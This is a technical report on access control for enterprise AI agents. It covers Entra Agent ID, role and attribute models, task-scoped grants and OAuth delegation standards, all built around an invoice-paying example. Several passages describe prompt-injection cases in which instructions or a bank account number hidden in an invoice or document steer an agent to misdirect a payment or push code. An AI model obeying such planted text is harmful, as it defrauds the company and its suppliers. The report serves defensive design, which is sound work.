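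Microsoft blocks agents from the most powerful roles in Entra, including Global Administrator, which controls the whole directory, User Administrator and Privileged Role Administrator. It also blocks them from custom roles. Agents can still have many other roles, including Exchange Administrator, which covers the company's email, and the administrator role for Dynamics 365 Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and business-management software. If Maria's company kept its books there, Microsoft's rules would not stop someone from giving the invoice agent that role.

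For the 200 clerks, an agent identity is still effectively a service principal, because it has standing permissions that don't depend on who asked. Microsoft's planning guide describes the access of agents that run without a user as "broad, tenant-wide", where a tenant is one organisation's Entra directory. The new design improves how the company manages these agents' identities, but it doesn't reduce the access they need to serve everyone.

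#### User accounts made for agents

Microsoft considers ordinary employee accounts a poor fit for agents. An agent can't meet rules that require a second factor or an approved laptop, because it has neither, and procedures for staff who change jobs or leave may cut it off by mistake. The agent would also appear in the company address list alongside employees.

The special user account avoids some of this. Microsoft intends it for agents that work as long-term "digital employees", with a mailbox, access to chats and a place in the personnel system. The account has no password, so nobody can sign in to it the way Maria signs in to hers, and it can't have privileged administrator roles. But it can join groups, and it gets the permissions of each group it joins. If an administrator adds it to the accounts-payable group so that it receives supplier emails, the agent can also pay suppliers if the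 group has that permission.

### Where the risk collects

In June 2026, Compass Security, a security-testing company, published an independent analysis of Entra Agent ID. Its main finding was that whoever controls the blueprint controls all its agents, and can use whatever permissions they have, because the blueprint has their credentials.

Compass ran about 460 tests of who could change which object, and 60 of the attempted changes succeeded. A blueprint's owners and anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role could make every change Compass tried on it, including changes to its credentials. Sponsors could do nothing technical except add more sponsors, as Microsoft intends. An owner may well be a developer who set up the agent and has no other special privileges. If the invoice agent can pay every supplier, that developer's account needs at least as much protection as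 the finance director's.

AI Administrator is also on Microsoft's list of roles that an agent may have. An agent with that role might be able to change other agents' blueprints, although Compass doesn't report testing this.

Entra blocks fewer dangerous permissions than Microsoft's description suggests. Microsoft says agents can't have write access or control across a whole tenant. Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity, and Entra blocked 97 of them, about 9%. Many of the others are probably harmless, but Entra allowed six that Compass classes as dangerous, some of them close in effect to permissions on the blocked list. Compass also found no restrictions on roles in Azure itself, where an agent could become an Owner, with full control of the resources concerned.

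An administrator checking an agent's permissions has to look at both the agent identity and its blueprint, because inherited permissions don't appear on the identity. The invoice agent could look harmless in the directory while its blueprint gives it access to every mailbox. Blueprints from outside suppliers need particular care, because the supplier keeps the credential. Compass recommends giving such agents high-impact permissions only with a clear need and monitoring, and using delegated permissions rather than the agent's own wherever possible.

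Compass did this work in about two weeks, while the product was changing quickly. It did not cover Conditional Access, Entra's rules for when a sign-in may succeed, which might have stopped some of what Compass found. Microsoft may also have changed the list of blocked permissions since then.

An earlier flaw had a similar source. The new agent identities were built on existing service principals, and permissions over the two were not fully separated. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reported that people with the role for managing agents could take over service principals unrelated to agents. Silverfort, which sells identity security, told Microsoft on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in all its cloud environments on 9 April, according to The Hacker News (2026).

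### Agents built on Amazon's cloud

Many companies build agents on more than one platform, and each platform may keep its own record of them. Agents built with Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models and agents, already received Entra identities when Microsoft (2026) announced in November that agents from Google, Salesforce and several others would too. By then, companies had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing them.

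If Maria's company had built its invoice agent on Bedrock, the agent would have a record on Amazon's side and an identity in Entra. Okta argues that a platform's own identity shows which agent acted but carries no information about the human's permissions, and sits outside the directory where the company reviews and revokes everyone else's access. An Entra identity addresses the second objection by letting the company apply its sign-in rules to the agent and revoke its access from the same place as Maria's, though Microsoft says the features vary by platform. The company would presumably have to manage separately any access the agent has through Amazon's own permissions.

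### Ownership, revocation and the missing task

If the invoice agent has its own identity, Entra requires it to have a sponsor who is responsible for it. Microsoft offers a way to transfer that duty automatically when the sponsor changes roles or leaves. If the agent starts paying the wrong suppliers, an administrator can disable it, or every agent made from the same blueprint, without interrupting Maria's work.

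The payment record is clearer too, although an investigator has to look up the logged identifier to learn that an agent made the payment. The planning guide says agents get explicit entries in the audit logs, but Microsoft says elsewhere that these logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default. An agent's actions appear as a service principal's, and those of its user account appear as a user's. None of these records would show that Maria asked for the payment unless the agent's own software had recorded her request.

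Microsoft has begun to address the problem of agents holding permissions all day for a job that takes minutes. In November it announced preview support for AI agents in its system for temporary privileged access (Microsoft, 2026). This would shorten the time in which a hijacked agent could use a powerful role, but the role would be as broad as before while it was active.

Entra can also create an agent identity when a task starts and delete it when the task ends. This comes close to the task-level identity that Kim and colleagues describe, and would give Maria's payment its own identity. But the new identity inherits its permissions from the blueprint, where an administrator set them in advance for every task of that kind, so an identity created only to pay her 4,200-euro invoice could still pay any of the company's suppliers.

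## Why roles and scopes are too coarse for an agent's task

Companies write permissions to cover whole jobs, and an agent gets permissions that broad whether it acts as a person or as a service principal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set a narrower ideal, that programs should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". But its example divides authority by occupation. At an airline, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his flights. Saltzer and Schroeder found it relatively easy to design a system with fixed permissions, but warned that letting running programs request changes to those permissions adds a lot of complexity.

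### What roles were built for

Ferraiolo and Kuhn wrote *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992) for ordinary companies and government offices, whose staff use data that belongs to the organisation. People often join, leave and change jobs, but a bank teller's duties change slowly, so an administrator can define the teller's role once and then only add and remove members. They called a role-based policy "the only logical choice" for an organisation with high staff turnover.

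Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave the idea a formal model. One table, *PA*, pairs permissions with roles, and another pairs users with roles. When a user signs in, she activates some or all of her roles, and her permissions in that session are

⋃ { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* }, taken over every active role *r*.

The formula has no term for the task. If Maria also had a role for closing the books at month-end, she could leave it switched off while paying invoices, which would bring her closer to least privilege, but she can't switch on only part of a role.

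Sandhu and colleagues wrote that roles were no panacea. Their model did not cover control over sequences of steps, such as those a purchase requisition passes through before it becomes an order. They also treated users as human beings, though they noted that the concept could extend to autonomous agents such as robots.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 design had a safeguard that an agent's permissions often lack. Its roles contained "transactions", each a program bound in advance to the data it could access. A teller and an accounting supervisor might both need to read and write the same files, but the teller could run only the deposit program, while the supervisor could run the one for corrections. The organisation was supposed to have certified these programs. Maria's agent has permission to create payments, but no certified program controls when it uses that permission.

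### Maria's role against one invoice

Suppose Maria's role contains 15 types of permission and her subsidiary handles 12,000 invoices a year from 900 suppliers.

| Permission types in Maria's role | What the role covers | What this invoice needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | All 12,000 | One |
| Read supplier records | All 900 | One |
| Create payments | Any supplier, up to 10,000 euros each time, any number of times | One payment of 4,200 euros |
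| Read purchase orders; read delivery notes | All of them | Perhaps one of each, if something doesn't match |
| Enter, correct and cancel invoices | All invoices | Nothing |
| Cancel payments; issue credit notes | All suppliers | Nothing |
| Read payment history; run reports; export reports | The whole subsidiary | Nothing |
| Email suppliers; request changes to supplier records | All suppliers | Nothing |

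The agent doesn't need ten of the 15 types, however the task goes. The three it certainly needs cover hundreds or thousands more records than the task requires. They also remain valid after use, so an agent that has paid the invoice once is still allowed to pay it again.

Excess permissions like these are common outside accounting too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a security vendor's analysis in which identities on cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated scripts attached to software projects. The vendor has a commercial interest in the problem, and neither figure is about AI agents. Still, Maria's case fits well with the paper's explanation that excess authority persists because the people who hold it mostly never use it.

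A role also grants the same permissions for very different tasks. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) gives the example of an engineering agent that has the same maximum permissions whether it is summarising a README file or debugging a failure in a live system.

### One role per task

One remedy is to split the role into smaller ones. Each of the 15 permission types can be in a role or out of it, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible roles, before counting limits on records, amounts or time. The company would never need most of them, and forty might cover everything its clerks do.

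Forty roles would still only describe kinds of task. A "pay an invoice" role with just the three necessary types would let the agent pay any of the 900 suppliers. Sandhu and colleagues allow a permission to be as specific as reading one particular file, so the company could write a role for this invoice alone. But it would then have to write 12,000 roles a year, use each one once, and delete it a few minutes later. Roles save work because they last, so writing one for each invoice would lose that benefit.

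Large organisations that try to make roles reflect changing conditions, such as the time of day, can end up with thousands of roles. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil call this "role explosion" in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (2010). In the worst case, *n* yes-or-no conditions require 2ⁿ roles. Even a conventional set of roles can take months to work out.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), Noyan argues that agents make it more practical to set permissions for each task. Companies settled for roles because nobody could reassign an employee's permissions for every task. But an agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so software could calculate the permissions as it assigns the work. That would remove most of the clerical labour, though the calculation would still have to be right.

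### Task-based authorisation in 1997

The idea of attaching permissions to tasks is almost three decades old. *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (Thomas and Sandhu, 1997) starts from the paper form, on which a signature permits certain actions for a limited time and one person takes responsibility for it. Ordinary access control has no equivalent. Anyone who holds a permission can use it any number of times, and the system does not count the uses.

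They proposed an "authorisation-step", the computer's equivalent of one signature. For Maria's invoice it would work like this:

1. The invoice reaches the payment stage, and the workflow software invokes the step. Until then nobody has permission to pay it.
2. Maria, one of several clerks entitled to sign, approves the payment. The system records her as the person responsible, and nobody can replace her for the rest of that step.
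3. The step becomes valid. The system switches on permission to create the payment, with a usage count of one.
4. The agent creates the payment, which uses up the count, and the system switches the permission off.

If the warehouse reports damaged goods after Maria has signed, the company can put the step on hold. The permission stops working until someone lifts the hold, and Maria doesn't have to sign again. In the systems Thomas and Sandhu were criticising, an administrator could revoke a permission but not suspend it.

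In formal terms, an ordinary permission combines a subject, an object and an action, so the set of permissions is a subset of *S* × *O* × *A*. Thomas and Sandhu add usage and validity counts, *U*, and authorisation-steps, *AS*:

*P* ⊆ *S* × *O* × *A* × *U* × *AS*.

The two additions tie each permission to one instance of one task, which is most of what a task grant for the invoice requires. The authors expected the scheme to run largely without an administrator.

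Step 1 is difficult because somebody has to define the workflow in advance, including its steps, the permissions each step switches on and which steps must come before others. A large company can do that for invoices, where the sequence hardly varies, and the 1997 design still looks sound for such work. It is much less useful when the software performing the task chooses the sequence itself.

### An agent writes its own requests

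Wei and Xiong (2026) argue in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that agents violate an assumption access control has made for sixty years, that trusted code fixes the set of requests a system will receive. They call an agent "a subject that writes its own program", which includes deciding when to stop.

In the paper's example, two agents produce the same report. One drafts it locally from approved records, while the other sends those records to an outside analysis service. If the company gives the second agent exactly the permissions its plan requires, the grant is "exact and still excessive", because the task didn't require sending the records outside the company.

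To pay Maria's invoice, the agent could look up the supplier's bank account in the supplier's record, or it could export all 900 supplier records to an online spreadsheet and search there. A company that fitted permissions exactly to the spreadsheet plan would approve the export of its entire supplier list to pay one bill.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) formalises this. Let Π<sub>*q*</sub>(*g*) be the plans that achieve goal *g* to at least quality *q*, let *A*(π) be the permissions that plan π requires, and let *G* be the permissions already granted. Conventional least privilege takes one plan π as given and trims the grant to *A*(π). The paper argues for also comparing the plans in Π<sub>*q*</sub>(*g*) that need only permissions in *G*, based on the access and disclosure each requires, its cost, and the effort it demands of the user.

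The quality threshold *q* matters because the plan with the smallest *A*(π) might skip the purchase order and so pay for goods that nobody ordered. A company that rewarded its agent only for using few permissions would encourage careless work.

By default, agents often don't choose the less privileged tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of them picked a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have worked. The paper proposes showing the planner how much privilege each option requires. Most systems currently apply permissions only when the agent tries to act, so the agent has no reason to prefer the narrower tool as long as both work.

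Maria also writes her own requests. She decides which invoice to open and whether to check the order, and no trusted code fixes that in advance, so I think Wei and Xiong's account of the old assumption fits conventional software better than it fits clerks. But Maria works through screens designed for accounts payable, at a clerk's pace, and an instruction hidden in an invoice won't make her export the supplier list. The agent has the same freedom without those restraints. Wei and Xiong present a model with proofs, and they say they haven't yet measured it in operation.

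If they are right, a company can't determine the minimum permissions from the task's name. An agent that pays an invoice using the supplier's record needs different permissions from one that uses the spreadsheet. *SkillScope* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. It counts an action as over-privileged when the user's request doesn't authorise it or the task doesn't need it. Maria's role permits exporting the supplier list whether she has asked for a supplier report or for one payment. By *SkillScope*'s test, the export is legitimate for the report, but for the payment, permission to export is an over-grant, a permission the task doesn't need.

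### What a scope leaves out

Like delegated access, OAuth scopes can narrow Maria's role, but only to the permissions that the scopes' designers defined. The introduction to the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a later addition to the standard, describes scopes as adequate for coarse requests, such as reading a user's profile, but not sufficient for "please let me transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A". Maria's request is of the same kind, for a larger sum.

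Suppose the agent also has to tell the supplier that the money is on its way. It needs a scope such as "send mail", which doesn't specify which mail or to whom, so the agent could also send the supplier list to a stranger.

Wei and Xiong trace how a user's restriction gets lost. The user intends to send one summary to Alice. The login service turns this into a credential that permits sending mail, and the mail system then checks that the credential is valid. Every component works correctly, but none limits the agent to sending that summary to Alice. They conclude that authorisation gets lost between components, so strengthening any single one won't restore it. They propose that the grant list permitted effects, such as disclosing a particular document to a particular person, instead of permitted tools.

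If a company tried to fix this with much finer scopes, it would move the role explosion into its login service. A scope is only a string, so the login service could in principle issue one named after the invoice and the amount, but the payment system would have to interpret each new name.

Fixing the list beforehand is also a problem because, as Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance*, a token's contents don't change after issue, while an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed. Narrow scopes therefore risk an under-grant, which withholds a permission the task needs, such as access to the purchase order when the invoice doesn't match it. Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform, and would rather limit the resources it can reach. For Maria, those would be this invoice, this supplier and this order. This is a big improvement,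 but limiting resources alone would still let the agent pay the right supplier twice.

### Rules about attributes and relationships

Attribute-based access control replaces the fixed list of permissions with conditions that the system checks at each request. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil give the example of a bank that admits tellers between 7:30 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon. Maria's company could allow a payment only if:

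- the requester works for accounts payable;
- the invoice has been approved and is still unpaid;
- the amount equals the amount on the invoice;
- the money goes to the bank account in the supplier's record.

These four conditions would prevent a second payment. They would also prevent the agent from sending the 4,200 euros to an account number hidden in the invoice's text, provided that nobody had tampered with the supplier's record. The company would write the conditions once for all 12,000 invoices, whereas it would need a separate role for each invoice to get the same protection from roles.

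Attributes make permissions harder to review. With roles, an auditor can look up what Maria may do. With attributes, he may have to run a large set of rules in the exact order in which the system applies them, and *n* conditions can produce 2ⁿ combinations. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil therefore recommend using both. In their example, four of a system's ten attributes rarely change and six vary from moment to moment. Using roles for the stable four and rules for the other six takes at most 16 roles and 64 rules, whereas using only roles or only rules could take up to 1,024. In their "role-centric" version, rules can only take permissions away from a role, so the role still shows the most that anyone with that role could do.

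Relationship-based access control decides who can access what by using recorded links between people and things. Google's Zanzibar works this way, and Ibrahim and Li use OpenFGA, an open-source system built on the same model. The company records that Maria is a clerk at a subsidiary and that the invoice belongs to that subsidiary. A rule lets clerks read their own subsidiary's invoices, and the system follows the links to decide whether Maria may open this one. The company adds one link for each new invoice and doesn't need to create a new role.

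This method can describe a single task well. The company could add a link that makes the agent the payer of this one invoice, with a condition that makes the link expire tonight, and remove it after the payment. OpenFGA supports such conditions.

But to add the link, some component must first identify which invoice the task concerns. The attribute rules have the same gap. All four conditions hold for every approved, unpaid invoice in the subsidiary, so the agent could pay one Maria didn't ask for. A fifth condition, that the invoice must be the one she asked for, would close the gap if the system had a record of her request. Ordinary software can record the invoice number when she picks it from a list, but if she types "pay the Hansen invoice" and Hansen has three open invoices, a person or a program has to determine which one she means.

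### When careful role design is enough

A defender of roles could reply that most of these problems come from badly designed roles. Microsoft published advice along these lines in July 2026. It tells companies to design agents' roles around discrete tasks rather than teams or the organisation chart. Each role should match the smallest meaningful unit of work, such as "Create a draft ticket". Companies should use separate roles for reading and writing, and limit each role by resource, type of data and operation. If a workflow needs more access, the agent gets a role with more access only for the length of that workflow. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable and putting the time limit on the entitlement.

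Roles and scopes are probably all a company needs for some agents. An agent that reads a support mailbox and writes draft tickets in a single queue does the same thing all day, so it needs nearly the same permissions on every run, and a person looks at the drafts. An agent that compares every new invoice with its purchase order needs to read all of them, so a role that covers all of them isn't excessive. Even the nightly payment run comes close, if the company adds the four attribute conditions, because its task is to pay every approved invoice that is due. In these cases a per-task grant would add complexity and remove very little authority.

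Companies may also be able to find good roles by experiment. The usual techniques for deriving roles from data require a history of who held which permissions, and a new agent has none. *PRISM* (2026) describes a method that removes tools from an agent and checks whether it can still finish its tasks. The resulting roles were 78.3% smaller than full authorisation, and they cut the possible reach of a hijacked agent from 100% to 15.9%. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks with them. Some of the failures may have had nothing to do with permissions, but a company that pays suppliers would want to know how many were caused by missing permissions. The method builds roles tool by tool, so for Maria's work it would keep "create payments", because the tasks fail without it. That tool can pay all 900 suppliers.

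Microsoft's own warnings are a reason not to rely on roles for a general assistant. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than intended because redesigning the role would take time. Microsoft also warns that roles that are reasonable individually can be dangerous in combination. Maria's assistant, for example, needs one role to pay an invoice in the morning, another to search her mail at noon and a third to prepare a supplier report in the afternoon. Unless the company removes each role when its task ends, an attacker who hides instructions in an invoice that arrives at four o'clock can exploit all three.

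## How authority passes from a person to an agent and on to other agents

Most proposals for limiting an agent's authority start from the same rule. The system should allow an action only if the person who asked may take it, the agent may take it, and the task grant covers it. If *U* is the set of things the person may do, *A* the set the agent may do and *T* the set in the task grant, then

effective authority = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*.

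Delegated access already combines Maria's permissions with the agent's, so the rule adds only *T*. It is easy to apply to one person, one agent and one payment, but harder when the agent hands work to other agents or when several people share the agent.

### Three limits on one payment

Suppose the invoice agent serves all 20 subsidiaries, and the company has capped each payment the agent makes at 5,000 euros because it is new. Maria works for one subsidiary and may pay up to 10,000 euros. The task grant, as sketched earlier, covers this invoice, this supplier's record and a single payment to the account in that record.

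| What the agent tries to do | Maria may (*U*) | The agent may (*A*) | The grant covers it (*T*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 4,200 euros to the recorded account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Make the same payment again | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Pay 4,200 euros to an account number hidden in the invoice | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read another subsidiary's invoices | No | Yes | No | Refused |
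| Read the purchase order | Yes | Yes | No | Refused, even if the task needs it |
| Pay a different invoice, for 7,000 euros, under a grant for that amount | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |

In the first five rows, *T* alone would have given the same result, because a correctly written grant contains only what both Maria and the agent may do. *U* and *A* matter when the grant is wrong or out of date. If the program that writes the grants mistakenly includes another subsidiary's invoices, *U* still excludes them, and if Maria loses her payment role at noon, *U* shrinks at noon. But if the program mistakenly includes the other 899 suppliers of Maria's own subsidiary, neither *U* nor *A* excludes them, because Maria and the agent may both pay them.

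### A token with two names in it

The payment system can apply Maria's limits and the agent's only if it knows about both. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program swaps one token for another. Their protocol, also known as RFC 8693, covers both impersonation and delegation, and only the delegation form fills in the actor field as well as the subject. A shortened token for Maria's payment might look like this:

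```
{
  "sub": "maria",                      // whose authority applies
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },   // who is using it
  "client_id": "clerk-assistant",      // the registered application
  "aud": "payment-system",             // where the token works
  "scope": "create_payments",          // the broad kind of action
  "exp": 1796428800                    // when it expires
}
```

The application and the agent have separate fields because several agents may run inside one registered application. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that tokens list all three identities, so that the receiving system doesn't have to infer the agent from the application's registration.

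If the payment system reads the token's subject, Maria, and ignores its actor, the agent, it applies Maria's cap of 10,000 euros instead of the agent's cap of 5,000. The 7,000-euro payment goes through, and the log shows a payment by Maria. The effect is the same as impersonation, even though the token contained the agent's name. The login service can refuse the agent a token with the scope "create_payments", but it can't enforce the agent's cap because it issues the token before anyone has specified an amount.

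A payment system may also overlook the actor by accident. McGuinness points out that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent an agent across token types, so deployments have to rely on their vendors' conventions.

### Passing part of the work on

Now suppose the invoice agent only coordinates. It asks a reader agent to extract the amount and reference number from the invoice, and a payment agent to create the payment. The reader agent handles text from outside the company, so if it received the whole task grant, any hidden instructions in the invoice would reach an agent that can pay.

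Attenuation is the rule that authority can only shrink as it is passed on. If *T*₀ is the original task grant, *T*₁ the part an agent passes to a second agent, and *T*₂ the part the second agent passes to a third, then

*T*₀ ⊇ *T*₁ ⊇ *T*₂.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) adopts this rule. The coalition is an industry group under the standards body OASIS. Its guidance forbids any step in a chain from exceeding the permissions of the delegating person or system, and recommends that each step have narrower permissions than the one before. It also recommends that a company set a maximum length for chains it controls. When outside agents are involved, the company can't control the length, so the coalition asks it at least to limit the scope and lifetime of the permissions it delegates.

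Under attenuation, agents can pass on only the permissions they hold, so the coordinator needs permission to pay in order to give it to the payment agent, although it never makes a payment itself. An attacker who takes over the coordinator could then have the money sent. The company could avoid this by having the login service issue separate grants directly to the reader and the payment agent, but then somebody has to know in advance which agents will do the work.

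#### Credentials that holders can only narrow

An ordinary access token doesn't let its holder produce a weaker copy. The holder has to go back to the login service and ask for one. Macaroons, a type of credential that Google researchers introduced in 2014, remove that step. They use a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. For Maria's invoice it could go like this:

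1. The payment system has a secret key, *K*. It chooses an identifier for the task, *m*, and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *m*). The coordinator receives *m* and *s*₀.
2. The coordinator adds a condition, *c*₁, "this invoice only", and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁).
3. It adds *c*₂, "read only", and computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂). The reader receives *m*, both conditions and *s*₂.
4. When the reader makes a request, the payment system starts from *K* and recomputes the chain. It accepts the credential if the last code matches and the request satisfies both conditions.

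The reader can't drop "read only" because it would need *s*₁, which it can't derive from *s*₂. It can add further conditions, such as an earlier expiry time, without contacting anyone.

This makes narrowing easy but doesn't force agents to do it. The coordinator still holds *s*₀ and could give that to the reader, by mistake or because an attacker persuaded it to. Anyone with a copy of a macaroon can also use it, unless one of its conditions ties it to a particular agent. And the payment system has to be able to evaluate every condition. It could easily enforce "at most 4,200 euros", but "only if the goods were satisfactory" would be hard to enforce.

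### Standards for longer chains

Maria's payment also passes through several programs after the agent sends its request. The payment system may call a service that screens suppliers against sanctions lists, then the ledger, then a connection to the bank. An attacker who controls one of these could change the amount or invent a payment.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token for requests that pass between a system's internal programs. The payment system's entry point sends the agent's access token and details of the request to a special token service. The service issues a signed transaction token, normally valid for minutes or less, which can include the user's identity, the call's parameters and the transaction's purpose. Each internal program receives the same token, checks the signature and independently determines whether to proceed. If a hacked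 ledger changes 4,200 euros to 42,000, the bank connection can compare the new figure with the signed one.

That comparison is possible only if the company put the amount in the token, because the draft makes such parameters optional. The token also locks in whatever the agent requested, so if an instruction in the invoice has already caused the agent to use an attacker's bank account, the token service signs that account number and every later program finds that it matches.

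Transaction tokens don't attenuate authority either, because they stay the same from one internal program to the next. They work only inside one "trust domain", a group of systems under common security controls. For scheduled work such as the nightly payment run, an internal program can request a token either in its own name or by impersonating a particular user. A company that allows impersonation would need strict rules about which programs may pick a user, because otherwise a timer could trigger payments in Maria's name.

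*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds a field for the agent that performs the action and another for the person or system that started it. An agent that works independently may leave out the second field.

#### Crossing into another company's system

If the supplier keeps its invoices in a portal run by another company, that company has its own authorisation server and no reason to accept a token from Maria's employer. But many such portals already let employees sign in through their employer's login service. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) reuses that trust. The application takes proof that Maria signed in to her employer's login service and exchanges it for a grant addressed to the portal. The portal's authorisation server accepts the grant and issues its own access token. This is the Cross-App Access method that Okta used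 in its salary test. It lets Maria's employer decide centrally which applications may connect to which outside systems.

The result is still an access token with scopes. If the portal's narrowest scope is "read invoices", the agent can read every invoice Maria can see there, however carefully her employer wrote the task grant.

When work crosses several such boundaries, a receiving system may want to know every agent that took part. Token Exchange allows a token to list earlier actors inside the actor field. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that there are no common rules for preserving that list from one exchange to the next or checking that it is true, and proposes six formats. A chain can be either declared or cryptographically verified, and in each case it can disclose all the actors, some of them or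 only the current one. Full disclosure would help an auditor at Maria's company, but the company may not want an outside portal to learn the name of every agent it uses.

These proposals are at very different stages. An individual draft is one that its author has posted to the IETF but no working group has adopted. Any draft version expires after six months unless a new one replaces it. The entry for identity chaining, which carries a user's identity between domains, comes from *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), a progress report by a team that has implemented it.

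| Proposal | What it would add to Maria's payment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange, by Jones and colleagues | A token that names both Maria and the agent | Approved by the IETF as a Proposed Standard |
| Identity chaining, per *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* | Maria's identity kept across separate domains | Approved; waiting for publication in June 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Signed details of the request for each internal program | Version 11 (30 July 2026); the working group agrees on it and plans to submit it for approval in December |
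| Identity Assertion grant, by Parecki and colleagues | Access to an outside portal through her employer's login | Working-group draft; version 04 is from 21 May 2026 |
| Actor Profile, by McGuinness | One consistent layout for the actor field | Individual draft, April 2026 |
| Actor chains, by Prasad and colleagues | A checkable list of all agents involved | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens for Agents, by Raut | Agent and requester fields in the transaction token | Individual draft, May 2026 |

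A company could therefore use an approved standard to put both names in its tokens today, but it has much less to rely on for proving what happened over three or four steps.

Official guidance is moving in the same direction. The Coalition for Secure AI wants delegation chains to stay visible in both credentials and logs, with checks at every step and at the system that finally acts. It recommends extending companies' existing login and access systems instead of replacing them, and NIST likewise advised in August that builders start from existing identity standards. In October, NIST followed its questions and warnings with a set of principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), part of its series on agents' identity and authorisation.

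### Adding agents to rules that already exist

A token records who had delegated to whom when it was issued. Ibrahim and Li would rather keep that information in the access-control system and have the system look it up at every request. They treat delegation as something like a contract whose terms can stop applying at any time, and they distinguish six types of delegation.

| Type of delegation | Meaning | Example |
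|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do whatever the person may do | The agent has all of Maria's access, as in impersonation |
| Scoped | The agent gets only some of the person's actions or resources | This invoice and this supplier's record |
| Conditional | The delegation works only while a condition holds | Only from inside the company network |
| Temporal | The condition is a time limit | Until six this evening |
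| Depth-bounded | Agents may pass the authority on at most *K* times | With *K* = 1, the invoice agent may use a reader, but the reader may not bring in anyone else |
| Group | Several people must authorise it | Two of three finance managers |

The method is an "overlay" on relationship-based access control. It adds agents, sessions and scopes as new kinds of object, and does not change the company's existing links and rules about clerks, subsidiaries and invoices. A session is one live run of an agent. A scope here is an organisational area, such as a subsidiary or project, rather than a label in a token.

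When Maria asks for the payment, the system records that she delegates to the invoice agent until six, and that the agent has a session in her subsidiary's scope. Let *D* be everyone who could read the invoice before the overlay. Let *G* be the agents with a live session in the right scope, and *C* the agents that a valid chain of delegations connects to a person who may read the invoice. Afterwards, those who may read it are

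*D* ∪ (*G* ∩ *C*).

The agent is removed from *C* when the delegation expires at six, or from *G* if someone ends the session earlier. Either way, the agent loses access at its next request without anyone having to revoke a token.

#### What the proofs establish

Ibrahim and Li prove three things about this construction. The first is that the overlay changes nobody's existing permissions. This follows because only agents can be in *G* ∩ *C*, and agents are a new type that no employee or existing account belongs to. A company could therefore install the overlay without rechecking what its 200 clerks can see.

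The second result is that an agent never gains access on its own. The system allows an agent to do something only if there is a person who may do it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that person to the agent, and a live session in a suitable scope. The third result, which follows from the second, is that the system refuses the agent once somebody removes the last such chain or session, or its conditions stop holding.

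These guarantees hold only if every request goes through the check and the recorded delegations are genuine. They also don't establish that authority shrinks at each step. Ibrahim and Li say that what counts as a narrower scope depends on the field, and they leave that decision to whoever designs the policy. Maria's company would have to decide whether "read all this supplier's invoices" is narrower than "pay this invoice", and probably neither contains the other.

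In Ibrahim and Li's example of an attack, a planning agent gives one assistant permission to read a design document and another permission to change code. The document contains an instruction to push the repository's contents to production. The reading assistant may try to follow it, but the attempt fails because that assistant has no access to the repository. In Maria's case, the reader agent couldn't pay anybody either, but it could pass on a false account number it had read to the payment agent, which does have permission to pay. The overlay limits which agents receive authority, but it doesn't stop false information from passing between them. The company would still need a grant that fixes the bank account to the one in the supplier's record.

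#### What the extra checks cost

Ibrahim and Li used OpenFGA to measure the overlay's effect on speed. They built eight sizes of artificial dataset modelled on Google Drive and five modelled on Slack, and ran each with and without agents. Each run had 1,000 operations on an ordinary Intel processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. The runs without agents only checked permissions. In the runs with agents, a fifth of the operations recorded new delegations and sessions, because agents come and go much faster than employees.

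| Largest data set | Recorded relationships, with overlay | Typical (median) check without overlay | Typical check with overlay | Average (mean) check, compared with no overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled on Google Drive | 786,300 | 5.3 ms | 6.8 ms | 2.2 times as long |
| Modelled on Slack | 386,700 | 3.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 2.16 times as long |

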